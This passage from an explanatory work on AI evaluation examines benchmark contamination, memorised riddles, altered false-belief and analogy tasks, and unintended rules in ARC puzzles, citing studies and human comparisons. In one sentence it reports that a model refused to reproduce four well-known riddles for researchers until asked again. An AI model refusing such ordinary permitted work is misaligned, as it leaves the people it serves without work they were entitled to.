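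The demonstrations may also fit more than one rule, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that a pair of grids they count as wrong might follow one of the others. On P-ARC, the models accepted 47–71% of the wrong outputs that people had produced or designed, and generally far fewer of those that programs had produced. Human errors are often near misses, so they are a demanding test of whether the model has the intended rule, but they are also the most likely to fit a reasonable alternative rule.

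Finally, the researchers generally ran the models at low reasoning effort to keep costs down. Claude passed all five uses on 37.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when it could reason before answering and on 21.8% when it couldn't, so higher settings would probably narrow the gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. Anyone can test those models on the P-ARC tasks, which are public, but models released after the tasks were published may have trained on the answers.

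## Correct answers recalled from training data

Benchmark puzzles are often on the web with their solutions. For example, Chollet published 800 ARC tasks with their answers in 2019, and anyone assembling training data since then could have included them. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. A model that has stored the answers can pass a test without having the concept it was designed to measure.

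### How a stored answer raises the score

A riddle may appear with its answer on hundreds of websites. Pretraining adjusts a model in small steps to make each next word of its training text more probable. If the riddle comes up many times in that text, the adjustments add up until its opening words make the rest of the riddle and its answer the most probable continuation. When a tester later asks the riddle, the model can answer correctly without working out the trick.

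A model can also do well on an item that was never in its training data if similar items were. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, calls this "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. The model fills in an answer from similar questions and answers, without the more general ability that the test is meant to measure. For instance, it might solve the box puzzle because it has seen many puzzles in which marks outside a frame disappear.

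Testers can avoid exact contamination by writing new items, but a model may still answer these by approximate retrieval, adapting answers to similar items in its training data. This is harder to prevent because a new item is usually an instance of a familiar type. It is also harder to distinguish from having the concept, since people also solve new problems by recalling old ones. Testers can tell the two apart only with items that resemble familiar ones but have different answers.

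Both routes make a model without the concept more likely to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with the concept passes an item 90% of the time. A model without it passes 95% of the time if it has stored the answer and 20% of the time if it hasn't. If the item is certainly new, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is stored, a model without the concept passes with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.65, and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

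A model that can reproduce a text can't always use the information in it. In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to invent 500 facts, such as that a film director called Paxton presented an idea to a producer called Helen and an actor called Blake. They then fine-tuned ten other small open models on ten wordings of each fact. When given the start of one of these sentences, the fine-tuned models completed it word for word 76–87% of the time. But when an incomplete sentence asked for a person by role, such as the director who had presented the idea to Helen and Blake, they gave the exact name only 10–24% of the time.

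Part of this gap came from the unfamiliar format. When the researchers added 30% of the questions to the training, exact answers to the others rose to 16–31%. The training also went from Paxton to the idea, while the question about the director went the other way, and language models often fail to reverse what they have learned. The result therefore shows that the models could recite a sentence and still fail a question that a person reciting it would find trivial, but it doesn't show that they understood nothing about the sentences.

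### What detection methods can show

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data, but outsiders rarely have access to it. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases, translations and worked examples of the same type. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023), a critique of a well-known result on analogies, argues that it is nearly impossible to confirm that the training data contains neither a problem nor anything derived from it.

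Some researchers have asked a model whether it knows a problem. Hodel and West consider this weak evidence because the answers are ambiguous. They asked ChatGPT for examples of one type of puzzle and it gave some, which suggests that its training data included such puzzles. But ChatGPT was trained on more data than the GPT-3 model whose results they were disputing.

A better method is to see whether a model can complete an item from its opening. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words in each of 30 popular riddles and asked for the rest word for word. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle. Giving 60% left mostly a stock closing question, which a model could guess. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost verbatim. All nine completed a riddle about an echo, which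 speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

A word-for-word completion is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, because so many exact words are very hard to guess. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle almost verbatim but closely paraphrased many others, and GPT-5.4 refused to reproduce four riddles until the researchers asked again. The test also covers only the wording of the question, so a model that passes may have stored the question without the answer, or stored both and still worked the answer out.

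Testers can also compare a model that finished training before a test was published with one that finished after. If the later model does better, contamination is one explanation, but it may just be more capable. If the two do equally well, they probably didn't rely on copies of that test, though both may have trained on older problems like it.

Keeping the test secret protects better against recall. ARC Prize scores commercial models on unpublished tasks, so their 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is unlikely to come from exact recall. But developers can train on the 800 public tasks and on any number of similar computer-generated tasks, so secrecy doesn't rule out approximate retrieval.

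### Changing the item so that the familiar answer is wrong

Even if we knew everything in a model's training data, we couldn't tell how it arrived at an answer. To investigate this, researchers change the test item so that the familiar answer becomes wrong but the concept needed stays the same.

Mitchell compares this to the controls that exposed Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Neither condition made the arithmetic harder. Hans had been reading the questioner's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

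The demonstrations in the box puzzle could instead show the red cells inside the box disappearing and the ones outside staying. A solver would still have to tell inside from outside, but one that reproduced the usual output would get the puzzle wrong. Moving the box to another corner would be a much weaker test, because treating the red cells the usual way would still be correct.

A simple model shows what a drop in score means. Suppose that a system answers a share r of the items by recall, which is always right on the originals and always wrong on the altered versions. It works out the remaining items and succeeds on them with probability s. Then

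score on originals = r + (1 − r) × s

score on altered items = (1 − r) × s

The difference between the scores is r, the share of answers the system recalls. If a system scores 90% on the originals and 40% on the altered items, it recalls half of its answers, and s, its success rate on the items it works out, is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. The drop therefore measures how much the system relies on familiar answers, not how well it works out the rest. Real systems don't divide their answers so neatly, but a drop is still evidence of reliance on familiarity rather than of a missing concept.

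People also need to take both the original and altered versions, because an alteration may make an item harder for anyone. The new wording may be awkward, for example, and people often reason better about familiar content. If people's scores fall as much as the model's, the model's drop is little evidence that it recalled the answers. If the model's score doesn't fall, that rules out only the kinds of recall that the alteration would have disrupted.

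Without a human comparison, lower scores on new tasks of the same type are hard to interpret. The models in the PotARCin study did much worse on new tasks than on public ARC tasks, and models also score lower on the new ConceptARC-100 tasks than on the public ConceptARC. The drop in PotARCin could be due to recall of the public tasks or to the new tasks being harder, and the study can't separate the two because it didn't measure how much harder people find the new tasks.

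### Altered riddles

Fascendini and colleagues included people in their study. They changed a few words in each of their 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the next day.

Nine models each answered all 60 items ten times. A hundred people, tested in person at Princeton University, each answered three riddles and three altered riddles. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense. The table shows results for some of the models and for the people.

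| Solver | Riddles completed almost verbatim | Correct on riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On average, the nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did much better on the altered riddles, so the models' drop can't be because the altered riddles are harder in general. In about 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

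The memory test links these errors to recall. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. The analysis controlled for differences between models and between riddles, so this pattern doesn't come only from large models both remembering more and reasoning better.

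Recall of particular riddles probably doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 63 percentage points, although it could complete only 43% of the riddles. Qwen3.5's fell by 23 points, and it could complete only one riddle. The completion test may have missed some memorized riddles, but it also looks as if the models had learned a general habit of giving trick answers to anything worded like a riddle, which would be approximate retrieval. A model can memorize riddles without learning this habit, since Gemini 3.1 Pro could complete as many riddles as Claude and still got 86% of the altered ones right.

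Claude knows that Monday follows Sunday, which is the knowledge the altered riddle requires, but it often fails to see that this knowledge is enough. Because its score dropped from 97.7% to 34.6%, the higher score should not be taken as evidence that Claude can tell when a question needs an inventive reading.

One objection is that "How is this possible?" implies that there is something to explain, so it is reasonable to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models are still responding to how a question looks rather than to what it requires. People saw the same misleading wording but looked for a trick in only about 12% of the altered riddles, which supports this reply.

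But unlike the models, most of the people apparently didn't know the original riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from people who did. Someone who has known the cowboy riddle since childhood might also blurt out the horse's name before noticing the word "Monday". It would be fairer to teach people the original riddles first and test them on the altered ones a week later.

The researchers also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, so the results show how the models tend to respond when they answer more or less immediately. The models might catch many of these errors if they could check their answers first.

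### False-belief stories

The best-known dispute about altered items concerns false-belief stories, which test whether a solver can keep track of what someone wrongly believes. In one standard type, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." She reads the label but can't see inside. A solver with the concept of a false belief should say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate. Psychologists have used such stories with children since the 1980s, so models can train on many descriptions of them that include the correct answers.

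Early in 2023, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved about nine in ten such tasks, roughly as well as young schoolchildren. He suggested that language models might have developed the ability to attribute mental states to others as a by-product of learning language. His stories were new, which made exact recall unlikely, but they followed the familiar pattern.

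Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded within weeks with small alterations to the task. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and should believe the bag contains it, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read the label and when she had filled the bag herself. These versions require the same concept, because a solver still has to work out what Sam believes from what she knows, but the usual answer is now wrong.

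Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. That seems right for the GPT-3.5 of 2023, because a model following the familiar pattern would have produced the same successes. But he relied on readers' sense that the altered stories are easy and didn't test people on them. A person skimming the story could miss the word "transparent", although probably few would be wrong about what Sam thinks is in a bag she filled herself.

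In 2024 Kosinski published a stricter test with 40 tasks. Each task combined a false-belief story with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass. A model that always gave the answer on the label would therefore fail every task. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5 passed 20%.

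Much of GPT-3.5's fall from about 90% to 20% could come from the scoring, which required correct answers on all eight stories. A model that got each story right independently with probability 0.82 would get all eight right about 0.82^8 = 20% of the time, so GPT-3.5 may still have handled most of the individual stories correctly. On the same assumption, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 96% on each story. That accuracy is good evidence against the simplest form of recall, though the true-belief stories were also a familiar type.

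These results come from older models. In the 2026 comparison described in the previous section, a Llama model answered questions about what a character knew almost perfectly, but those questions don't include cases where an altered detail makes the familiar answer wrong, so they don't show whether newer models still rely on the pattern. Rerunning Ullman's stories wouldn't show this either, because they have been public since 2023 and a current model that answers the transparent-bag story correctly may have been trained on text about it.

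Fascendini and colleagues recount that Ullman later applied the same method to pictures. He gave image-processing models a drawing arranged like a famous optical illusion in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths. The lines in his drawing really did differ in length, but the models still reported an illusion.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The most extensive exchange of studies using altered test items concerns letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy in a simple setting. For example, if `a b c d` changes to `a b c e`, what should `i j k l` change to? Most people say `i j k m`, because they replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet.

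In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 was more accurate overall, and the kinds of problem that were hard for the students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any direct training for it.

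Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the ordinary alphabet and on familiar problems. They shuffled the letters and gave the solver the new order, which began with the 14 letters in the first line below:

```
x y l k w b f z t n j r q a ...

One step:    x y l k → x y l w     t n j r → t n j q
Two steps:   x y l k → x y l b     t n j r → t n j a
```

In a shuffled alphabet, the idea of "the next letter" is the same as before, but memories of the ordinary alphabet no longer help. Hodel and West first showed their examples to Taylor Webb, who expected the changes to make the problems much harder for people too. They then tested 121 students, whose accuracy stayed high. With the shuffled alphabet and two-step changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where the answer uses letters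 already in the problem.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the number of shuffled letters from two to 20 and also replaced the alphabet with invented sequences of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabets became less familiar, most of all with symbols.

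The harder problems in the same study show why the human comparison matters. On problems with one further complication, such as a reversed or doubled target string, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 averaged 27%. People's accuracy on these problems also dropped substantially when symbols replaced the letters. The harder problems alone would have provided little evidence about whether GPT-4 depended on familiar material.

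Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices that Webb and colleagues invented for their original study. Each matrix is a three-by-three grid with a missing entry, which the solver fills in by finding the pattern. The table shows accuracy on the original matrices and on two variants.

| Solver | Original, last entry missing | Missing entry in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
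| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Lewis and Mitchell found no sign of brittleness when they swapped the symbols in the matrices, as researchers have also done in ARC grids. But when they moved the gap, GPT-4's score fell by 33 points, although it could identify the gap's position in all nine versions of a simple example. One likely reason is that when the last entry is missing, solving the matrix is the same as continuing the text, which is what language models are trained to do. It is hard to tell whether this reflects reliance on familiar material or difficulty with the layout, but people had neither problem.

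### The counting reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) reply in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabets add a difficulty unrelated to analogy. To solve such a problem, a model has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, which requires precise counting, and language models count badly. In their test, GPT-4 correctly identified how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, although the distances never exceeded two places.

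They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Unprompted, it wrote short programs to look up the letters' positions. In the two-step example above, counting from zero, `x y l k` becomes 0, 1, 2, 3 and changes to 0, 1, 2, 5. The model then has to identify that the last number has gone up by two and apply the same change to 8, 9, 10, 11. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Without it, GPT-4 scored 21.7%, and when the researchers told the code-running version not to use code, it scored 22.5%. Reasoning in writing helped GPT-4 somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

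Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report in the preprint of the reply, which has the same title, that GPT-4 with code did about as well as people but solved only 70 of 120 problems. Nine of its 50 errors came from problems with a step of two, where it assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it.

The preprint also tests whether GPT-4 could have trained on Hodel and West's published problems. Without using code, a version whose training data ended in April 2023, before the problems were published, did about as well as the newer version. When using code, GPT-4 did equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet. Having seen the exact problems in training therefore can't explain GPT-4's success.

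A critic could say that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, which GPT-4 then solved by approximate retrieval. Webb and colleagues accept that the code made the problem familiar, but point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones. For analogy, this is a fair answer, because GPT-4 had to choose the recasting itself, and it is hard to see how it could have done that without some grasp of which relation mattered. GPT-4's success with code also makes its low scores without code poor evidence that it couldn't make analogies.

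Difficulty with counting explains the failures less well when the step is a single place, because the next letter is right beside the given one in the list. Lewis and Mitchell had checked this by asking the models for the letters immediately before and after a given letter in each fictional alphabet, and the models were generally accurate. They could evidently use the list, at least for neighbouring letters, but still often failed the analogies.

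Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) checked this in more detail in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* They gave five simple problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four models from 2024, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and finally in a list of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
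|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did worse than GPT-4o in the Latin alphabet but better in the symbol list, and their accuracy did not fall from one alphabet to the next. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the letters or symbols one and two places before and after a given one. Llama did well in Latin and Greek but badly with symbols, which matches its analogy scores and fits the counting explanation. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. So trouble finding positions may account for most of Llama's drop but not for Claude's.

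These results show that Claude's success in the Latin alphabet depended partly on that alphabet, whereas the children's didn't. They don't show that the models had no grasp of "the same change", because Claude still solved nearly half of the symbol problems, and guessing would rarely produce the right string.

The models in this dispute are also old now, and Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (short pieces of text), too few to write out any reasoning. Current models usually reason at length, and many can run code, so they would probably do much better. Any retest should use a newly shuffled alphabet, because Hodel and West's has been online since 2023.

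## Correct answers reached by rules the test did not intend

A model cannot recall the answers to new puzzles, but it may still solve them with a rule the designer did not intend. Researchers call a rule a shortcut, or an unintended rule, when it fits the examples or gives correct answers without using the concept the test was built around. The four-direction rule for the box puzzle is an example.

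Odouard and Mitchell describe shortcut learning, a term from work on neural networks trained on large datasets, as picking up subtle statistical correlations between inputs and correct answers that let a system answer without understanding the concept. They say shortcuts are more likely when a system chooses from a list of answers than when it has to produce its own, and that computer-generated puzzles can contain biases their makers overlooked. Chollet designed ARC to avoid these problems by making the tasks by hand, giving few examples and requiring the solver to construct whole grids.

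However, having few examples makes it easier to find a rule that fits by coincidence. Suppose each of three demonstrations shows five objects, two of which disappear. There are ten possible pairs, so a rule that picks a pair on irrelevant grounds has a 1 in 10 chance of matching any one demonstration and a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all three. A person usually tries a handful of ideas about position, shape or size and is unlikely to find such a rule. A solver that tries several thousand combinations of features will probably find a few. If the output is one cell in one of five colours, the chance of matching all three rises to 1 in 125.

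### Two puzzles with unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ConceptARC task in which the top and bottom objects disappear and the others stay. People described the rule in roughly those words, and so did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, smallest first, used their colour codes to break ties, and removed the first two. The codes are numbers that serve as arbitrary labels for colours, but Gemini used their numerical order.

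The invented grids below show how the two rules can agree on a demonstration and disagree on a new input.

```
Demonstration    Remove top and    Remove first two by
input            bottom objects    size, then colour code
0 1 1 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
0 0 4 4 0        0 0 4 4 0         0 0 4 4 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
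2 2 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0

New input
0 4 4 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 4 4 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0        0 0 1 1 0         0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
2 2 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
```

All the objects are the same size, so Gemini's rule depends entirely on the colour codes. In the demonstration, the objects coded 1 and 2 happen to be at the top and bottom. In the new input, the top and middle objects have swapped colours. This makes no difference to a person, but Gemini's rule now removes the middle object and keeps the top one. In the real task, Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations, but its output for the test input was wrong.

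In the other task, the input is a single row of cells and the output is the colour of the middle cell. OpenAI's o3 stated that rule. Claude's rule was to sort the least common values in numerical order and return the second one, or the only one if there was just one. The rows below are also invented.

| Input | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 5 3 5 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 1 6 8 8 | 6 | 6 |
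| 4 2 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 5 5 5 8 | 5 | 8 |

The rules give the same answers on the first three rows and different answers on the last two. They gave the same answer on the real test input, so Claude got full credit, as did Gemini, which had found a very similar rule. It was impossible to tell from the scores that o3 had used the middle position and the other two hadn't.

### How the researchers sorted the rules

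Beger and colleagues tested how common this is by giving all 480 ConceptARC test inputs to three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a rule in plain words along with each output grid and allowed one attempt per item. The models received the grids as arrays of digits in some runs and as images in others, and could sometimes write and run Python code. The study first appeared in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* The researchers revised and retitled it in 2026, and Mitchell lists the new version among the papers for that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

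For comparison, the team used unpublished records from the original ConceptARC study. People in that study saw images, drew the output in an on-screen editor, and described their rule if they had solved the puzzle.

The team sorted the rules by hand into three classes. Intended rules express the abstraction the designers had in mind. Unintended rules work on every demonstration but don't capture that abstraction. Incorrect rules, such as o3's rule of removing all the smallest objects in the top-and-bottom task, fail on at least one demonstration. One team member classified each rule, a second checked the classification, and the team discussed any disagreements.

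Four raters also classified the same 192 rules independently, and any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. The team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average was 0.70, which implies that raters would have agreed on about 49% of the rules by chance. Beger and colleagues call this substantial agreement, and it seems good enough for comparing large groups of rules. But two raters disagreed on about one rule in seven, so the label on any single rule is uncertain. The raters could also have been influenced by the wording of a rule, which often shows whether a person or a model wrote it.

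### The rules behind the correct answers

With text input and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 66.0% for Gemini and 60.2% for Claude. Claude would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. People scored 73%, which is lower than in the original ConceptARC study because this figure counts only first attempts.

The comparison of rules across models uses runs in which the models could use Python. With Python, o3 scored 75.6%. The table shows the percentage of each solver's correct grids that came with each class of rule.

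| Rule given with a correct grid | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Unintended | 20.9 | 19.7 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Incorrect | 6.3 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Not classified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 18.8 |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. In the run without Python, where o3 scored 77.1%, the figure was about 32%. Unintended rules account for most of the difference between o3 and people, because people also sometimes gave an incorrect rule with a correct grid. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, an earlier poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues, includes an example in which o3's output grid was correct, but its rule didn't mention top or bottom and failed on two of the demonstrations.

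The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the team couldn't classify 18.8% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Some were unclear, and some people hadn't really answered the question. If all these people had used unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, because someone who solves a puzzle and writes a useless description probably just didn't bother to explain. If the unclassified rules were like the others, the human figure would be about 9%. So the gap is probably real, although the share of correct answers with a confirmed intended rule is nearly the same for people and o3, and higher for Claude.

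Most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule. But if the test had required both a correct grid and an intended rule, o3's score would have fallen from 75.6% to 55%, and people's from 73% to about two thirds, assuming again that their unclassified rules were like the rest. That would have put o3 behind people instead of slightly ahead.

### How often unintended rules work

The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how often each class of rule led to a correct grid. The table omits people because the original study didn't collect their rules for incorrect grids.

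| Correct grids, by rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 of 275 (96%) | 210 of 221 (95%) | 212 of 276 (77%) |
| Unintended | 76 of 137 (55%) | 57 of 105 (54%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Incorrect | 23 of 65 (35%) | 23 of 147 (16%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |

An intended rule, applied correctly, gives the right grid by definition, so the high success rates in the first row aren't surprising. The second row shows that o3's unintended rules led to a wrong grid almost half the time on the benchmark's own test inputs, even though they fit every demonstration. Some of these errors may be slips on items that were also harder to describe, but the unintended rules don't extend as well as the intended ones.

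We can also use these counts to estimate the likelihood ratio from the first section. When o3 stated the intended rule, it got the grid right 96% of the time. When it stated another rule, it got the grid right in 99 of 202 cases, or 49%. The ratio is about 2, so a correct grid only doubled the odds that o3 had stated the intended rule. Stating the intended rule is probably closer to having the concept than producing one correct grid is, though it isn't the same thing.

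Testing each rule on more inputs would raise the ratio only if some of them made the unintended rules fail. In one task, for example, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. Other shapes cover part of the bottom one, so its density is usually low. This rule works on the demonstrations and on all of the task's test inputs. But a thin ring on top of a large solid square can have a lower density than the square, and Claude's rule would then pick the ring.

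Unintended rules were especially common in tasks about stacks of overlapping shapes. When the tasks were presented as text, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended for this concept, compared with an average of about 30% across all 16 concepts. Few of the rules mentioned one shape being in front of another. A model's overall score on ConceptARC is therefore much weaker evidence about its grasp of some concepts than of others.

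### Which rules should count as unintended

The rules based on colour codes are clearly unintended, because the designers could have numbered the colours differently without changing the puzzle. Other cases are more debatable. One ConceptARC task requires removing magenta cells that lie outside a shape. Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it was directly next to a black area that extended to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this rule as using connections between neighbouring cells in place of the concept of containment.

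But being outside a closed shape means there is a path to the edge of the grid that doesn't cross the shape. A rule that checked for such a path would give the right answer on the grid with four boxes, where the four-direction rule fails. It would treat a box with a gap in its wall as open, as some people would. A model using this rule might have a good concept of being inside, expressed in terms of cells because its input consisted of cells.

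Gemini's rule would leave behind the centre of a solid 3 by 3 magenta block outside the shape. It would delete the eight outer cells because they touch the black area, but keep the centre cell because it touches only other magenta cells. A person would see one object outside the shape and remove all of it.

The models' vocabulary suggests that they often worked in this way. The researchers compiled two lists of words, one related to objects, such as "shape", "line" and "square", and one specific to grids, such as "cell", "row", "value" and "index". For each list, they counted how many rules for correct grids contained at least one of its words. People's rules were much more likely than the models' to contain object words and much less likely to contain grid words. People still mostly talked about objects when they gave unintended rules, whereas the models used object words less often in their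 unintended rules than in their intended ones.

This is suggestive, but the words in a rule don't necessarily show which concept the model used. In the middle-colour task, o3's rule was to return the "middle element" of a list, and it gave a formula for that element's index. Because it contains the word "index", the rule counts as using a grid-specific term, although the raters correctly classed it as intended. The models were also describing arrays of digits, for which "row" and "value" are natural words, while people were describing coloured pictures. The researchers chose the words after reading the rules, and they call the analysis preliminary.

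### Whether a stated rule is the one the model used

The method depends on whether the rules that models state in their answers describe how they produced their grids. A model could produce a grid in one way and describe another, so the team checked whether each grid was the one the stated rule would produce. With text input, the two matched in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, excluding cases in which the rule was unclear or the grid was missing or badly formatted.

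A match is weak evidence when several rules would give the same grid. If a model answered 4 for the row `2 4 7` because 4 was in the middle, but then described its choice in terms of frequency, the answer would match both rules. The check therefore can't show that o3 used the unintended rules it stated for the 76 correct grids.

o3 also stated an unintended rule with 61 wrong grids, which are better evidence of the rules it used. The match rate of 98.1% allows only about nine mismatches in the entire run, so most of these wrong grids must have been what the stated rule would produce. It is much more likely that o3 used the rules it stated than that it used the intended rules and made errors that happened to fit its inaccurate descriptions. This makes it reasonable to believe that o3 also used many of the unintended rules it stated with correct grids, although it may have described some of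 those inaccurately.

Even if the stated rules are accurate, they don't show that the models lacked the intended concepts, because a model could state the intended rule in one run and an unintended one in the next. When each model answered 48 items three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times for only 54–56% of the items. In the run with Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of the 480 items, but across all its text runs it did so at least once for 86%.

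So o3 could evidently find the intended rule for most of the puzzles, but it didn't settle on that rule as reliably as people seem to. This matters for *same use* because two solvers who know all the same concepts will still disagree about new cases if one tries position first and the other tries colour codes. As with grue, people also share which groupings they try first.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily wrong. Claude's frequency rule fits all the demonstrations, and Beger and colleagues stress that they don't consider such rules incorrect, only different from those based on human abstractions. ARC is, however, designed on the assumption that a simple combination of basic notions, such as objects and positions, is better than a complicated one. "The middle colour" seems obviously simpler than Claude's rule partly because people see the row as a picture. In some fields, such as the study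 of protein sequences, an unfamiliar pattern that works may be what researchers want from a model. An unintended rule becomes a problem if researchers conclude from a high ARC score that the model uses the notions ARC was built around.

### Pictures instead of digits

People saw coloured grids, which have no order from 0 to 9 to notice. If they had received arrays of digits, as the models did, they might have used some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues agree that nobody has tested this. They reply that others have cited high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the unintended rules undermine that claim whatever people would do with digits. This is a good reply about the scores, but it leaves open whether the models' rules differed from people's because of the models or because of their input.

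Giving the models images makes the comparison fairer, but the models were bad at reading them. The table shows the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

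On ConceptARC, o3 scored slightly higher than people when it received the grids as digits, but far lower when it received images like those people saw. Python helped o3 with the images, probably because it let o3 use image-processing software to find a grid's size and the colours of its cells.

In the image runs with Python, o3, Gemini and Claude all produced rules that captured the intended abstraction more often than they produced correct grids. For o3, 40.0% of rules captured the abstraction and 29.2% of grids were correct. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. Switching from text to images lowered o3's share of correct grids by 46 percentage points but its share of intended rules by only 17.

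The raters found perceptual errors, such as miscounted rows, slightly misplaced objects and wrong colour codes, in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. Many of the wrong grids therefore came from misreading the picture or misplacing cells rather than from missing the idea. The same method lowers the estimate of what the models understood from text and raises the estimate for images.

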